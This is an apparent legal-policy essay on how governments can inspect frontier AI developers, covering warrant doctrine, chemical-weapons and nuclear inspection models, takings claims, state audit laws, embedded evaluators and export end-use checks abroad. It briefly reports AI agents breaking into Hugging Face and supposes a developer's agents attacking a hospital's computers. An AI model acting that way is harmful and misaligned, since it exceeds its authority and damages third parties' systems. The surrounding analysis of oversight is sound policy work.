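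For AI companies, the right to a review matters most under statutes that make refusal a crime, such as the Defense Production Act. A developer that turned inspectors away and asked for a warrant would have a strong defence if prosecutors charged it for that refusal alone. But staff could delete logs remotely while a judge considered the objection, even if an officer guarded the server hall, so any duty to preserve the logs would have to apply during that time.

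### Burger's exception

Some businesses lose the right to insist on a warrant. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his register of vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers checked identification numbers against a police computer, found stolen vehicles and arrested him. The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the inspection because dismantling cars was a "closely regulated" business, whose owners can expect less privacy. Even in such a business, inspectors may enter without a warrant only under three conditions:

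- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must make clear to owners that inspections will take place and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York met the first condition because thieves stole more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976. It met the second because stolen parts pass quickly through a junkyard, so a delay could defeat the inspection. It met the third because the statute let officers inspect only during business hours, and only the required records and the vehicles those records covered.

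The exception does not always let inspectors force their way in. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents had broken the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, but Congress had made refusal punishable by a fine and had not authorised force. If an AI statute did the same, inspectors would still need a judge's approval to force their way into a locked server hall.

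States can also give companies more protection than the federal Constitution does. New York's highest court rejected the *Burger* exception under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so state inspectors there could not rely on it to enter an AI company, although federal inspectors could.

### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

In *Patel*, the Supreme Court noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and car dismantling. It refused to add hotels, although cities had regulated inns for centuries.

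The argument for adding frontier AI to the recognised industries starts with its danger. The Supreme Court (2015) found that nothing about running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" comparable to the risks of those industries. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the government could make a stronger case for AI than it had for junkyards. The industry's youth would not by itself defeat that case. In a 1981 mining case, the Court thought it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never face inspections without a warrant merely because its regulation was recent. The Court repeated the point in *Burger*, where New York's inspection rule was three years old at the time of the search.

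Evidence held by AI developers is also easy to destroy. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a case about a gun dealer, the Court distinguished firearms from building defects, which are hard to hide or repair quickly. A data centre's activity logs are much more like firearms in this respect.

The argument against applying the exception to AI developers is that the exception depends on how closely the law already regulates a business, so danger alone is not enough. A gun dealer in 1972 had a federal licence and received a copy of the rules every year, so an inspection came as no surprise. Nobody needs a federal licence to train an AI model, and the government's review of models before release is voluntary. Developers must obey consumer protection and workplace safety law, but so must nearly every business. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the exception on the basis of such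 general laws, because the exception would then become the rule.

Congress could not make AI development a closely regulated industry merely by passing an inspection law. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a case about a Kansas couple who train bird dogs, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit noted that *Patel* had not counted the disputed inspection rule itself as evidence of close regulation, because such a rule would then justify itself. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether kennels are closely regulated. Hawkins reports in *A new federal ruling may reshape how Kansas conducts inspections* that the trial court ruled that they are not, emphasising that training and boarding dogs is not inherently dangerous. The trial court barred routine inspections without consent or a warrant, although Kansas had been licensing kennels since the 1990s.

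Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, also reads *Patel* as narrowing the exception. Three of the five justices in the majority (Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer) have since left the Court, so a later decision could widen the exception again.

Under the law as of early December 2026, AI developers have a much stronger case against warrantless inspections than the government has for them. The danger from AI is real, but the industry is too lightly regulated to justify such inspections. Congress could change this by requiring licences for the largest training runs, setting detailed security standards and fixing how often inspectors will visit. Even then, it should be wary of making consent to inspections a condition of the licence. Kansas law treated anyone who accepted a kennel licence as having agreed to inspections, and animallaw.info notes that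 an appeals court revived a claim that the state could not make a licence depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights.

The government would lose little by using warrants instead of inspecting without them. Under *Camara*, inspectors should normally apply for a warrant only after a company refuses entry, but they may apply earlier if they have a good reason to need immediate entry, such as the risk that the company will delete its logs. With a warrant, inspectors could arrive unannounced and would not have to show that AI development is a closely regulated industry, as the junkyard business is.

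### Fitting in international inspectors

When the United States agreed to admit international inspectors, it had to reconcile that promise with these cases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state undergoing a challenge inspection must give the greatest access it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

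Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government must give written notice of an inspection and ask the site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent. That person may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then apply to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. What it has to prove depends on the type of inspection.

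A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the convention covers the site and that the site's selection followed the convention's procedures. This puts the *Barlow's* rule into statute, but with an international body's method of selecting sites instead of the Labor Department's.

A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause to believe that evidence is at that site. The Senate insisted on this when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It is debatable whether the Constitution required it, since *Barlow's* lets inspectors use evidence of a violation to get an administrative warrant. But possessing chemical weapons is a serious crime in the United States, so a search for them resembles a criminal investigation.

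The higher standard creates a problem in the cases challenge inspections are meant for. Another government may have good intelligence that it will not show to an American judge. If it offers only a satellite image of unusual activity, the judge may well refuse the warrant. If Congress copied this clause for an AI treaty that used odd patterns of electricity use to trigger inspections, the same problem would arise. An administrative warrant would be easier to get, as long as the treaty set the trigger in advance and applied it equally to every data centre.

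Under the 2006 statute that implements the United States Additional Protocol, the government also begins by seeking a site's consent, which the site may withhold for any reason. If the site refuses, the government needs only an administrative warrant, even if inspectors suspect a false declaration. To get the warrant, it must either present specific evidence that the site's reports are wrong or incomplete, or show that the site was chosen under a general plan with neutral criteria.

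| | Chemical weapons statute (1998) | Additional Protocol statute (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Written notice and a request for consent | Written notice and a request for consent |
| Routine or neutral selection, after refusal | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Inspection based on suspicion, after refusal | Criminal search warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Entry without consent or a warrant | No provision | Possible for access at two hours' notice or less, if the Fourth Amendment allows it |
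| Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection | Civil and criminal penalties | Civil and criminal penalties |
| National security | The president may deny an inspection | The protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance |
| Special claim for lost secrets | Yes | No |

Congress left the courts to decide when entry at such short notice, without consent or a warrant, is constitutional. The government has a good argument that it is constitutional at a nuclear power plant, because the plant operates under a detailed federal licence. Copying the rule into an AI statute would achieve little while developers have no such licence.

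The president's power to deny an inspection is a much greater obstacle than any warrant. The 1998 statute lets the president refuse a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a refusal could put the United States in breach. Inspectors, however, would have no remedy in an American court. Other states could copy the clause, as they could the American exclusion from the Additional Protocol, and such a clause in an AI treaty could cancel the right of inspection.

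### When disclosure becomes a taking

The government may owe a developer compensation for an inspection even if the search is reasonable. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. It objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

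- Before October 1972 the law made no firm promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably rely on one.
- From then until the end of September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Using or disclosing that data against the promise could be a taking.
- After that, the law stated openly how the agency could use and disclose data. A company that still applied to sell a pesticide had accepted those terms.

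How much compensation the government owes an AI developer therefore depends largely on the confidentiality clause. A developer's unpublished code and model weights would probably qualify as trade secrets, since their value depends on rivals not having them. An inspector who reads the code and keeps it secret has probably not taken any property. If the government passed the code to a competitor after promising not to, it would very likely owe compensation.

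Congress could warn developers in advance that inspectors will share certain findings, as it did with pesticide makers, but the warning may not be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, because permission to keep selling cigarettes was not a fair exchange for the recipes. The Supreme Court also narrowed *Monsanto* somewhat in *Horne* (2015), when it rejected the idea that raisin growers had given up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. It described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. A law requiring AI developers to disclose the results of dangerous-capability tests fits that description well, but a law requiring them to disclose their training methods fits it badly unless the methods themselves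 are the hazard.

Companies also have a property right to exclude people from their land. In *Cedar Point Nursery* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court added that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. Short visits to a data centre should therefore not count as takings, but a company could argue that permanently stationed inspectors are different.

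A company usually cannot use the takings clause to stop an inspection, because *Monsanto* held that the company's remedy is to seek compensation afterwards. Compensation is harder to win if an employee of an international body leaks its secrets, since the United States could argue that it took nothing. Congress closed this gap in the chemical weapons statute, which lets a company sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for a taking by an international inspector as if an American official were responsible.

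The company must give the government a year's notice, during which the government has to seek redress through diplomacy and other means. In court, the company must first present enough evidence to support a finding that inspectors divulged or took its information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. If the company wins, the government is supposed to recover the money from those responsible, and the statute provides for sanctions against them.

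The court must consider, among other evidence, whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That makes sense for a chemical process that a company has guarded for decades, but AI competitors often match one another's results within months without stealing anything. The government could therefore end up paying for losses caused by ordinary competition. An AI statute could keep the shift in the burden of proof but require more specific evidence, such as copied code or a forensic match between two sets of weights.

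### Entering a rented data centre

Suppose Congress has passed a law authorising inspections of AI developers under administrative warrants. A developer trains its models in a locked hall of a data centre in Ohio. A cloud company owns and runs the building, and other customers rent the neighbouring halls. Federal inspectors want to count the developer's chips and compare its activity logs with the training runs it has reported.

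Inspectors could first ask for consent, but the cloud company cannot consent to everything. In *Camara*, the building's manager let the inspectors into the shared areas, and the Supreme Court noted that the city did not claim this permission covered the tenant's rooms. Earlier cases had held that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house, nor a hotel clerk to a search of a guest's room. Those decisions suggest the following division for the data centre.

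| What inspectors want to see | Whose consent probably counts |
|---|---|
| Lobby, loading bay, power and cooling equipment | The cloud company's |
| The developer's locked hall | The developer's |
| Machines that several customers share | The cloud company's for the hardware; each customer's for its own files |
| The cloud company's electricity and billing records | The cloud company's |

The contract between the cloud company and the developer could change the result in the second row. Someone who shares control of a place can normally consent to a search of it, so the cloud company's consent might be enough if its staff used the hall as freely as the developer's staff did. A right to enter to replace broken chips is probably not enough, just as a hotel's right to send in cleaners does not let it consent to a police search of a guest's room.

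Both implementing statutes allow the owner *or* the occupant, among others, to give consent. If Congress copied that wording into an AI law, inspectors could comply by getting the cloud company's consent and still violate the developer's constitutional rights. The AI law should require consent from whoever controls the space being inspected.

If the developer refuses, the inspectors can apply for an administrative warrant. They might show the judge that the law covers every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips, that the regulator visits each of them once a year, and that this one is due. The application should identify the developer's hall and the types of log the inspectors need. A warrant for "the data centre" would be risky because it could cover other customers, whom the inspectors have given the judge no grounds to inspect. Once the judge issued the warrant, the cloud company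 would have to open the outer doors and the developer would have to open its hall. If either refused, the judge could hold it in contempt.

Entering without consent or a warrant would probably be unlawful except in an emergency, because AI development is not yet closely regulated. For example, if the developer's AI agents were attacking a hospital's computers from the data hall, officials could enter to stop them. It might be better to ask the cloud company to cut the power, since that would not require a search.

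Emergency entry also has a time limit. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed fire officials to stay in a burned furniture store for a reasonable time to find the cause of the fire, but held that they needed a warrant or consent to return weeks later. Officials who entered an AI developer's facility to stop an attack could likewise stay long enough to work out how it started, but they would need a warrant or consent to come back the following month and check the rest of the developer's training records.

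## Access through auditors and resident evaluators

A legislature can get access to an AI developer without sending officials. It can require the company to hire an auditor or admit an outside evaluator, and require a report of the findings. An auditor periodically checks whether the company has met a set of requirements. An evaluator tests models and safeguards, and an embedded or resident evaluator works inside the company for a long period. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most powerful models, but only Illinois requires an audit.

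### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

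The auditor checks compliance with duties that begin on the same date, mainly the duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages its internal use of them. The company writes the framework, so weak rules are not themselves a violation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which leaves some room for criticism.

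The act gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. It gives no right of entry. The act mentions the company's premises only in a restriction, under which the company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and may forbid notes and copies. An auditor who wanted to see a server hall would have to argue that it counts as "materials", a word that fits documents and log files much better than a room.

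The auditor also has no express right to question staff. The act protects certain safety employees who report dangers to the state, federal authorities or managers, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. An engineer who volunteered a warning during an audit would have to look for protection in another law.

If a company hires no auditor, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act does not list refusing access as a separate violation, but the attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the act requires. The argument is strong because the same subsection requires both the audit and access to the materials. The auditor cannot sue. The penalties are small relative to revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about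 every 26 minutes, and even the smallest company the act covers takes in more than that in a day.

The report goes first to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report itself, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act does not require a company to give the state an unredacted report, although the drafters apparently expected the state to hold some, since another section exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests.

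Suppose a developer's framework limits the ability to copy its weights to 20 named employees. The auditor reads the access records in a locked room at the developer's office and finds 60 accounts with that ability, some held by contractors. The auditor's report must describe this as a deviation and recommend a remedy. The company may black out the passage on cybersecurity grounds, as long as it describes the kind of information it removed and explains why. If the attorney general learns enough to sue, the company faces a penalty for not complying with its own framework. If the framework had promised only "appropriate access controls", the auditor would have had much less to report.

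Using a private auditor does not remove the constitutional limits on searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A court could treat a compulsory AI audit the same way. The Illinois act would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because a company that thinks an auditor has asked for too much can refuse and argue its case in court before paying anything.

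### California and New York

California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations to operate in California.

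Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that under an early version of the bill, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Dropping that presumption made the law less attractive to developers but safer for the public, because certification without careful checks could have protected a negligent developer.

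The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with the same agency. Unlike the Illinois act, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) usefully requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. A developer that kept the auditor away from its servers could not present the audit as complete. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, which may prefer not to publish it.

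New York considered a compulsory audit and abandoned it. The governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit in the act as first signed, with a report for the public and the state's homeland security division. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the audit's removal to the March 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces it to an earlier amendment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the old article with a new one, and none of the new section headings concerns audits.

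Under the amended act, a large developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, and may report that none were. The Department of Financial Services, which enforces the act, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", MultiState notes. The department could use this to ask for more detail about evaluators, but would have trouble using it to restore the audit requirement, because hiring an auditor is neither reporting nor publication and the legislature chose to leave the requirement out.

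| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register | Nobody |
| What the auditor may see | All materials reasonably necessary | What the developer agrees to show | What the developer agrees to show; the report must list gaps | No provision for an auditor |
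| Right to enter premises | None; the developer may require on-site reading | None | None | None |
| Who receives the report | The developer, then the public and two state offices, with redactions | No rule for individual assessments; verifiers report yearly on their own methods to the state | The developer | No audit report |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | A verifier can lose its designation | An auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for breaches of other duties (BillTrack50 (2026)) |
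| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027; criteria due a year later | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)) |

None of the four laws creates a power to inspect a developer's premises. The Illinois act comes closest, but it provides only for a private firm to demand information on the state's behalf.

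### Evaluators by invitation

The voluntary promises of September 2026 go further than these laws in one respect, because they bring outsiders into the company. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first proposal was to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

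An embedded evaluator could see things that an annual auditor would miss. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days. Someone who worked at OpenAI for a year could notice that a team had stopped running a test, and ask why while the people involved still remembered. But this access still depends on the company's consent, so the company can end it when an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

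On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). An auditor under the accord would therefore have weaker rights than one under the Illinois act, even if the companies gave the auditor better access.

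By early October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that an embedded evaluator had started work under the September pledges, and no signatory appears to have named its auditor under the accord. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). Clayton may be the promised overseer.

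### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American nuclear power plants, has stationed resident inspectors at them for decades. It authorised the programme in 1977 and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, until each plant had at least two inspectors who lived nearby and worked only there.

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC provide for inspections of licensed activities. The practical duties are in section 50.70 of the agency's regulations, which in its long-standing form requires a plant's owner to:

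- provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspector
- give the inspector "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once the inspector has shown identification and met the security, radiation and safety rules
- make sure that staff do not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to

A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, so these details may have changed.

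On an ordinary day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logs, listens to planning meetings and watches maintenance work. The inspector sends the findings to the NRC, which publishes regular inspection reports. If an owner kept the inspector out, the NRC could fine it or suspend its licence, which would stop the reactor from selling electricity.

An inspector who spends years at one plant may begin to see problems as its managers do, which is a form of regulatory capture. The NRC has long limited how long an inspector can stay at one site, and in recent decades the limit has been seven years. Supervisors visit to check the inspector's objectivity, and resident inspectors spend time inspecting other plants. NRC staff may not own shares in the companies they regulate. The plant pays for the inspector's hours, but it pays the agency at a rate set by regulation and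 cannot choose the inspector.

These protections do not always work. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout the years the damage took to form. The agency had also let the plant postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner, and its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The inspectors had all the access they needed, but access is of limited use if inspectors overlook the evidence or their superiors are reluctant to act.

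A rule for AI developers could copy most of section 50.70. "Access provided regular employees" would mean a desk and a login with an engineer's permission to read code, training records and internal messages. A resident evaluator in San Francisco could not see the chips in a Texas data centre, but could watch the software that assigns training jobs to them. The detailed technical conditions in a reactor's licence would be harder to copy, because a resident evaluator at an AI company today would have little more than the company's own framework to check against.

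### Making the promise enforceable

A contract is the quickest way to make a voluntary commitment binding. Anthropic could sign an agreement that gave an evaluation organisation a desk and a login for a fixed term. If Anthropic later locked the evaluators out, they could sue, but they would probably win little money, because the lockout would cost them only their fee. Courts are reluctant to force two organisations to keep working together, and American courts do not enforce a contractual penalty out of proportion to the likely loss. The contract would work better if the other party were a large customer. A government department that bought access to a model could make the evaluators' presence a condition of the purchase, and stop paying if the company removed them.

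A licence condition has more force because a company that breaks it can lose the right to operate, as a nuclear plant operator can. Congress or a state would first have to create a licence for training AI models.

The third route is a statute, and existing laws already provide part of it. The Illinois act requires a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and makes it a violation not to follow the framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework that two evaluators would always have employee-level access to its systems, the Illinois attorney general could seek penalties from 2028 if the company shut them out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the promise could become enforceable there sooner.

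A serious weakness of this method is that a company can change its framework. Illinois requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The promise would bind the company only until the company withdrew it, though withdrawing it publicly would be embarrassing. A legislature could fix this by putting the evaluators' access in the statute, with the wording of section 50.70 and a daily penalty.

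Illinois could also rely on a federal standard. Developers may comply with the act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, and breaking the federal standard then violates Illinois law. The White House accord does not qualify in its present form because the federal document must require independent audits and the accord is voluntary. If a federal agency made the accord's auditor mandatory, Illinois could enforce that requirement.

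### Paid by the company under audit

A developer that hires and pays its own auditor can reward a lenient one with another contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid huge debts. Critics of AI audits fear that auditors paid by developers could be similarly lenient and miss dangers that could kill people.

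Illinois has three rules to keep auditors independent. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the audit's result, and the report must disclose conflicts of interest. The second rule stops a company from withholding the fee over an unfavorable result. But the company chooses its auditor every year, so it can still apply the most likely form of pressure, which is to hire someone else the next year. The act also does not clearly forbid the auditor from selling the company other services, because it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest".

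California's AB 1405 is stricter in some ways. Auditors may not review their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. Nor may they negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that ban, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as the audit ends. The European Commission's rules for its appointed experts leave the same gap. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's rules.

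The best evidence on whether such arrangements can work comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits and each plant picked and paid its auditor. Under that system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other people recheck some readings and later rewarded accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants polluted less.

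The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Rechecking an AI audit would also cost far more, because judging whether a company can control its AI agents is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Still, the results support the critics' main point that auditors tend to please the companies that choose and pay them. They also show that private auditors can do honest work when someone other than the company assigns them, so a state does not have to replace them with officials.

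Illinois could adopt this arrangement with a fairly small amendment. Its emergency management agency already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The agency could collect the audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations have the necessary skills and many of their staff have worked for the developers they would audit. The agency could instead give each developer a different auditor every two or three years, chosen from those with no recent ties to that developer.

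## Facilities in another country

A developer can train its models in a data centre abroad, where officials from its own country have no right of entry. International law lets a state make rules for some conduct outside its borders, but its officials need the host state's consent to enforce those rules on foreign territory.

The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished between applying a law to events abroad and enforcing it abroad in the *Lotus* case (1927). A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, eight people had died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The court held that Turkey could apply its criminal law to the collision because no rule of international law forbade it. It also held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Governments today usually expect a firmer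 link, such as the company's nationality or harm at home, before they accept that a foreign law applies to events abroad. The limit on enforcement is much less controversial.

Congress could therefore authorise fines against an American developer for keeping inspectors out of its data centre in Malaysia, but American officials could not force their way in. According to Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), Britain has long taken a restrictive view of powers over events abroad, while the United States has often claimed them since the Second World War.

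Logging in remotely from their own country may not avoid the problem for officials. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Ordering a domestic company to produce what it controls abroad is safer. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities do this with data held by communications and cloud companies. Officials can obtain an activity log this way, but they still cannot check it against the machines.

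A host state can consent to inspections in advance by treaty, as states do when they accept the Additional Protocol. Without a treaty, a government can make inspections a condition of something the host or the company wants, or a private party can obtain access by contract.

### Export licences and end-use checks

Many countries want American AI chips, and the United States can attach conditions to their sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences. It can check a buyer before granting a licence and visit again after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. Officers posted at American embassies make many of these visits, called end-use checks. For chips, an officer might compare serial numbers with the shipping records and ask who uses the machines.

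The officer has no right to force entry. In China, for example, the checks are based on a 2004 understanding between the two governments, under which China's commerce ministry arranges the visit and its officials attend.

The validated end user scheme allowed a foreign company that had passed a review to receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the scheme to data centres through *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). *New data center validated end user authorization* (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024) notes that the data centre programme excluded destinations in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargoes, which includes China. The programme was therefore most useful to places such as the Gulf states.

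An operator had to give up considerable privacy in return. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to provide details of their customers and security measures, and that the host country would have to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". The Bureau of Industry and Security lists other possible terms, including regular reporting and agreeing to facilitate on-site compliance reviews.

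The programme recognised that a visit needs the consent of both the operator and the host state. The operator can let inspectors into the building, but it cannot waive the host state's right to keep foreign officials out of the country. If the host state gives an assurance that does not cover visits, it could still refuse an inspector a visa.

On-site reviews, like export inspections inside the United States, have a narrow purpose. They check whether the chips have been moved and whether the operator has complied with its terms. BIS could probably add a term on protecting model weights, but a term specifying which requests the models must refuse would be harder to justify.

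The rules have changed repeatedly since. In January 2025 BIS replaced the programme with two kinds of authorisation, universal and national, which *New BIS License Types* (2025) describes. That May, before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the new rule and planned to repeal it. Because the announcement did not amend the regulation, the status of the 2024 programme became unclear. A company that wants to rely on the programme would have to ask BIS which version of the rules it applies.

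Individual licences can carry similar conditions. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it began to consider licences to export somewhat less powerful chips to China case by case. One condition was that an independent laboratory test the chips in the United States before shipment. That test needs no permission from China, but it cannot show what happens to the chips after they arrive.

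### When a host refuses a check

The department adopted a policy in October 2022 for governments that obstruct its visits. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts to put the foreign company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to the company harder. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List. Once the company is on that list, exporters need a licence for the goods the listing covers, often all goods subject to American export rules, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

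A company suffers when its government refuses inspections, even if the company would have welcomed them. This gives local businesses a reason to lobby their government to allow them. In December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China allowed checks. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed them. Russia was already under severe sanctions after invading Ukraine, so it had little more to lose by refusing.

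Based on the figures behind the draft superintelligence agreement, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois audit law, in the 120 days before BIS starts the second listing. Both lists also restrict future exports but do not stop chips already delivered from running. A licence could partly address this by requiring operators to switch off chips that nobody can verify, as the draft agreement would, but BIS would need a way to confirm remotely that they had done so.

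### The comparison with drug factories

The United States inspects medicine factories abroad even though it has no power to enter them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out about 3,000 foreign inspections of all kinds a year. A factory in India can turn FDA inspectors away, but the rule that makes a medicine illegal to sell after a refused inspection also applies to imports. The FDA can then have the factory's shipments stopped at the border.

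Under the equivalent rule for food, the United States must refuse entry to food from a foreign factory if either the owner or the host government keeps inspectors out. An owner who does not admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request counts as having refused inspection, unless the two sides agree on a different period. If Congress banned the sale of access to models from uninspected sites, it could copy the food rule's wording to cover refusals by host governments.

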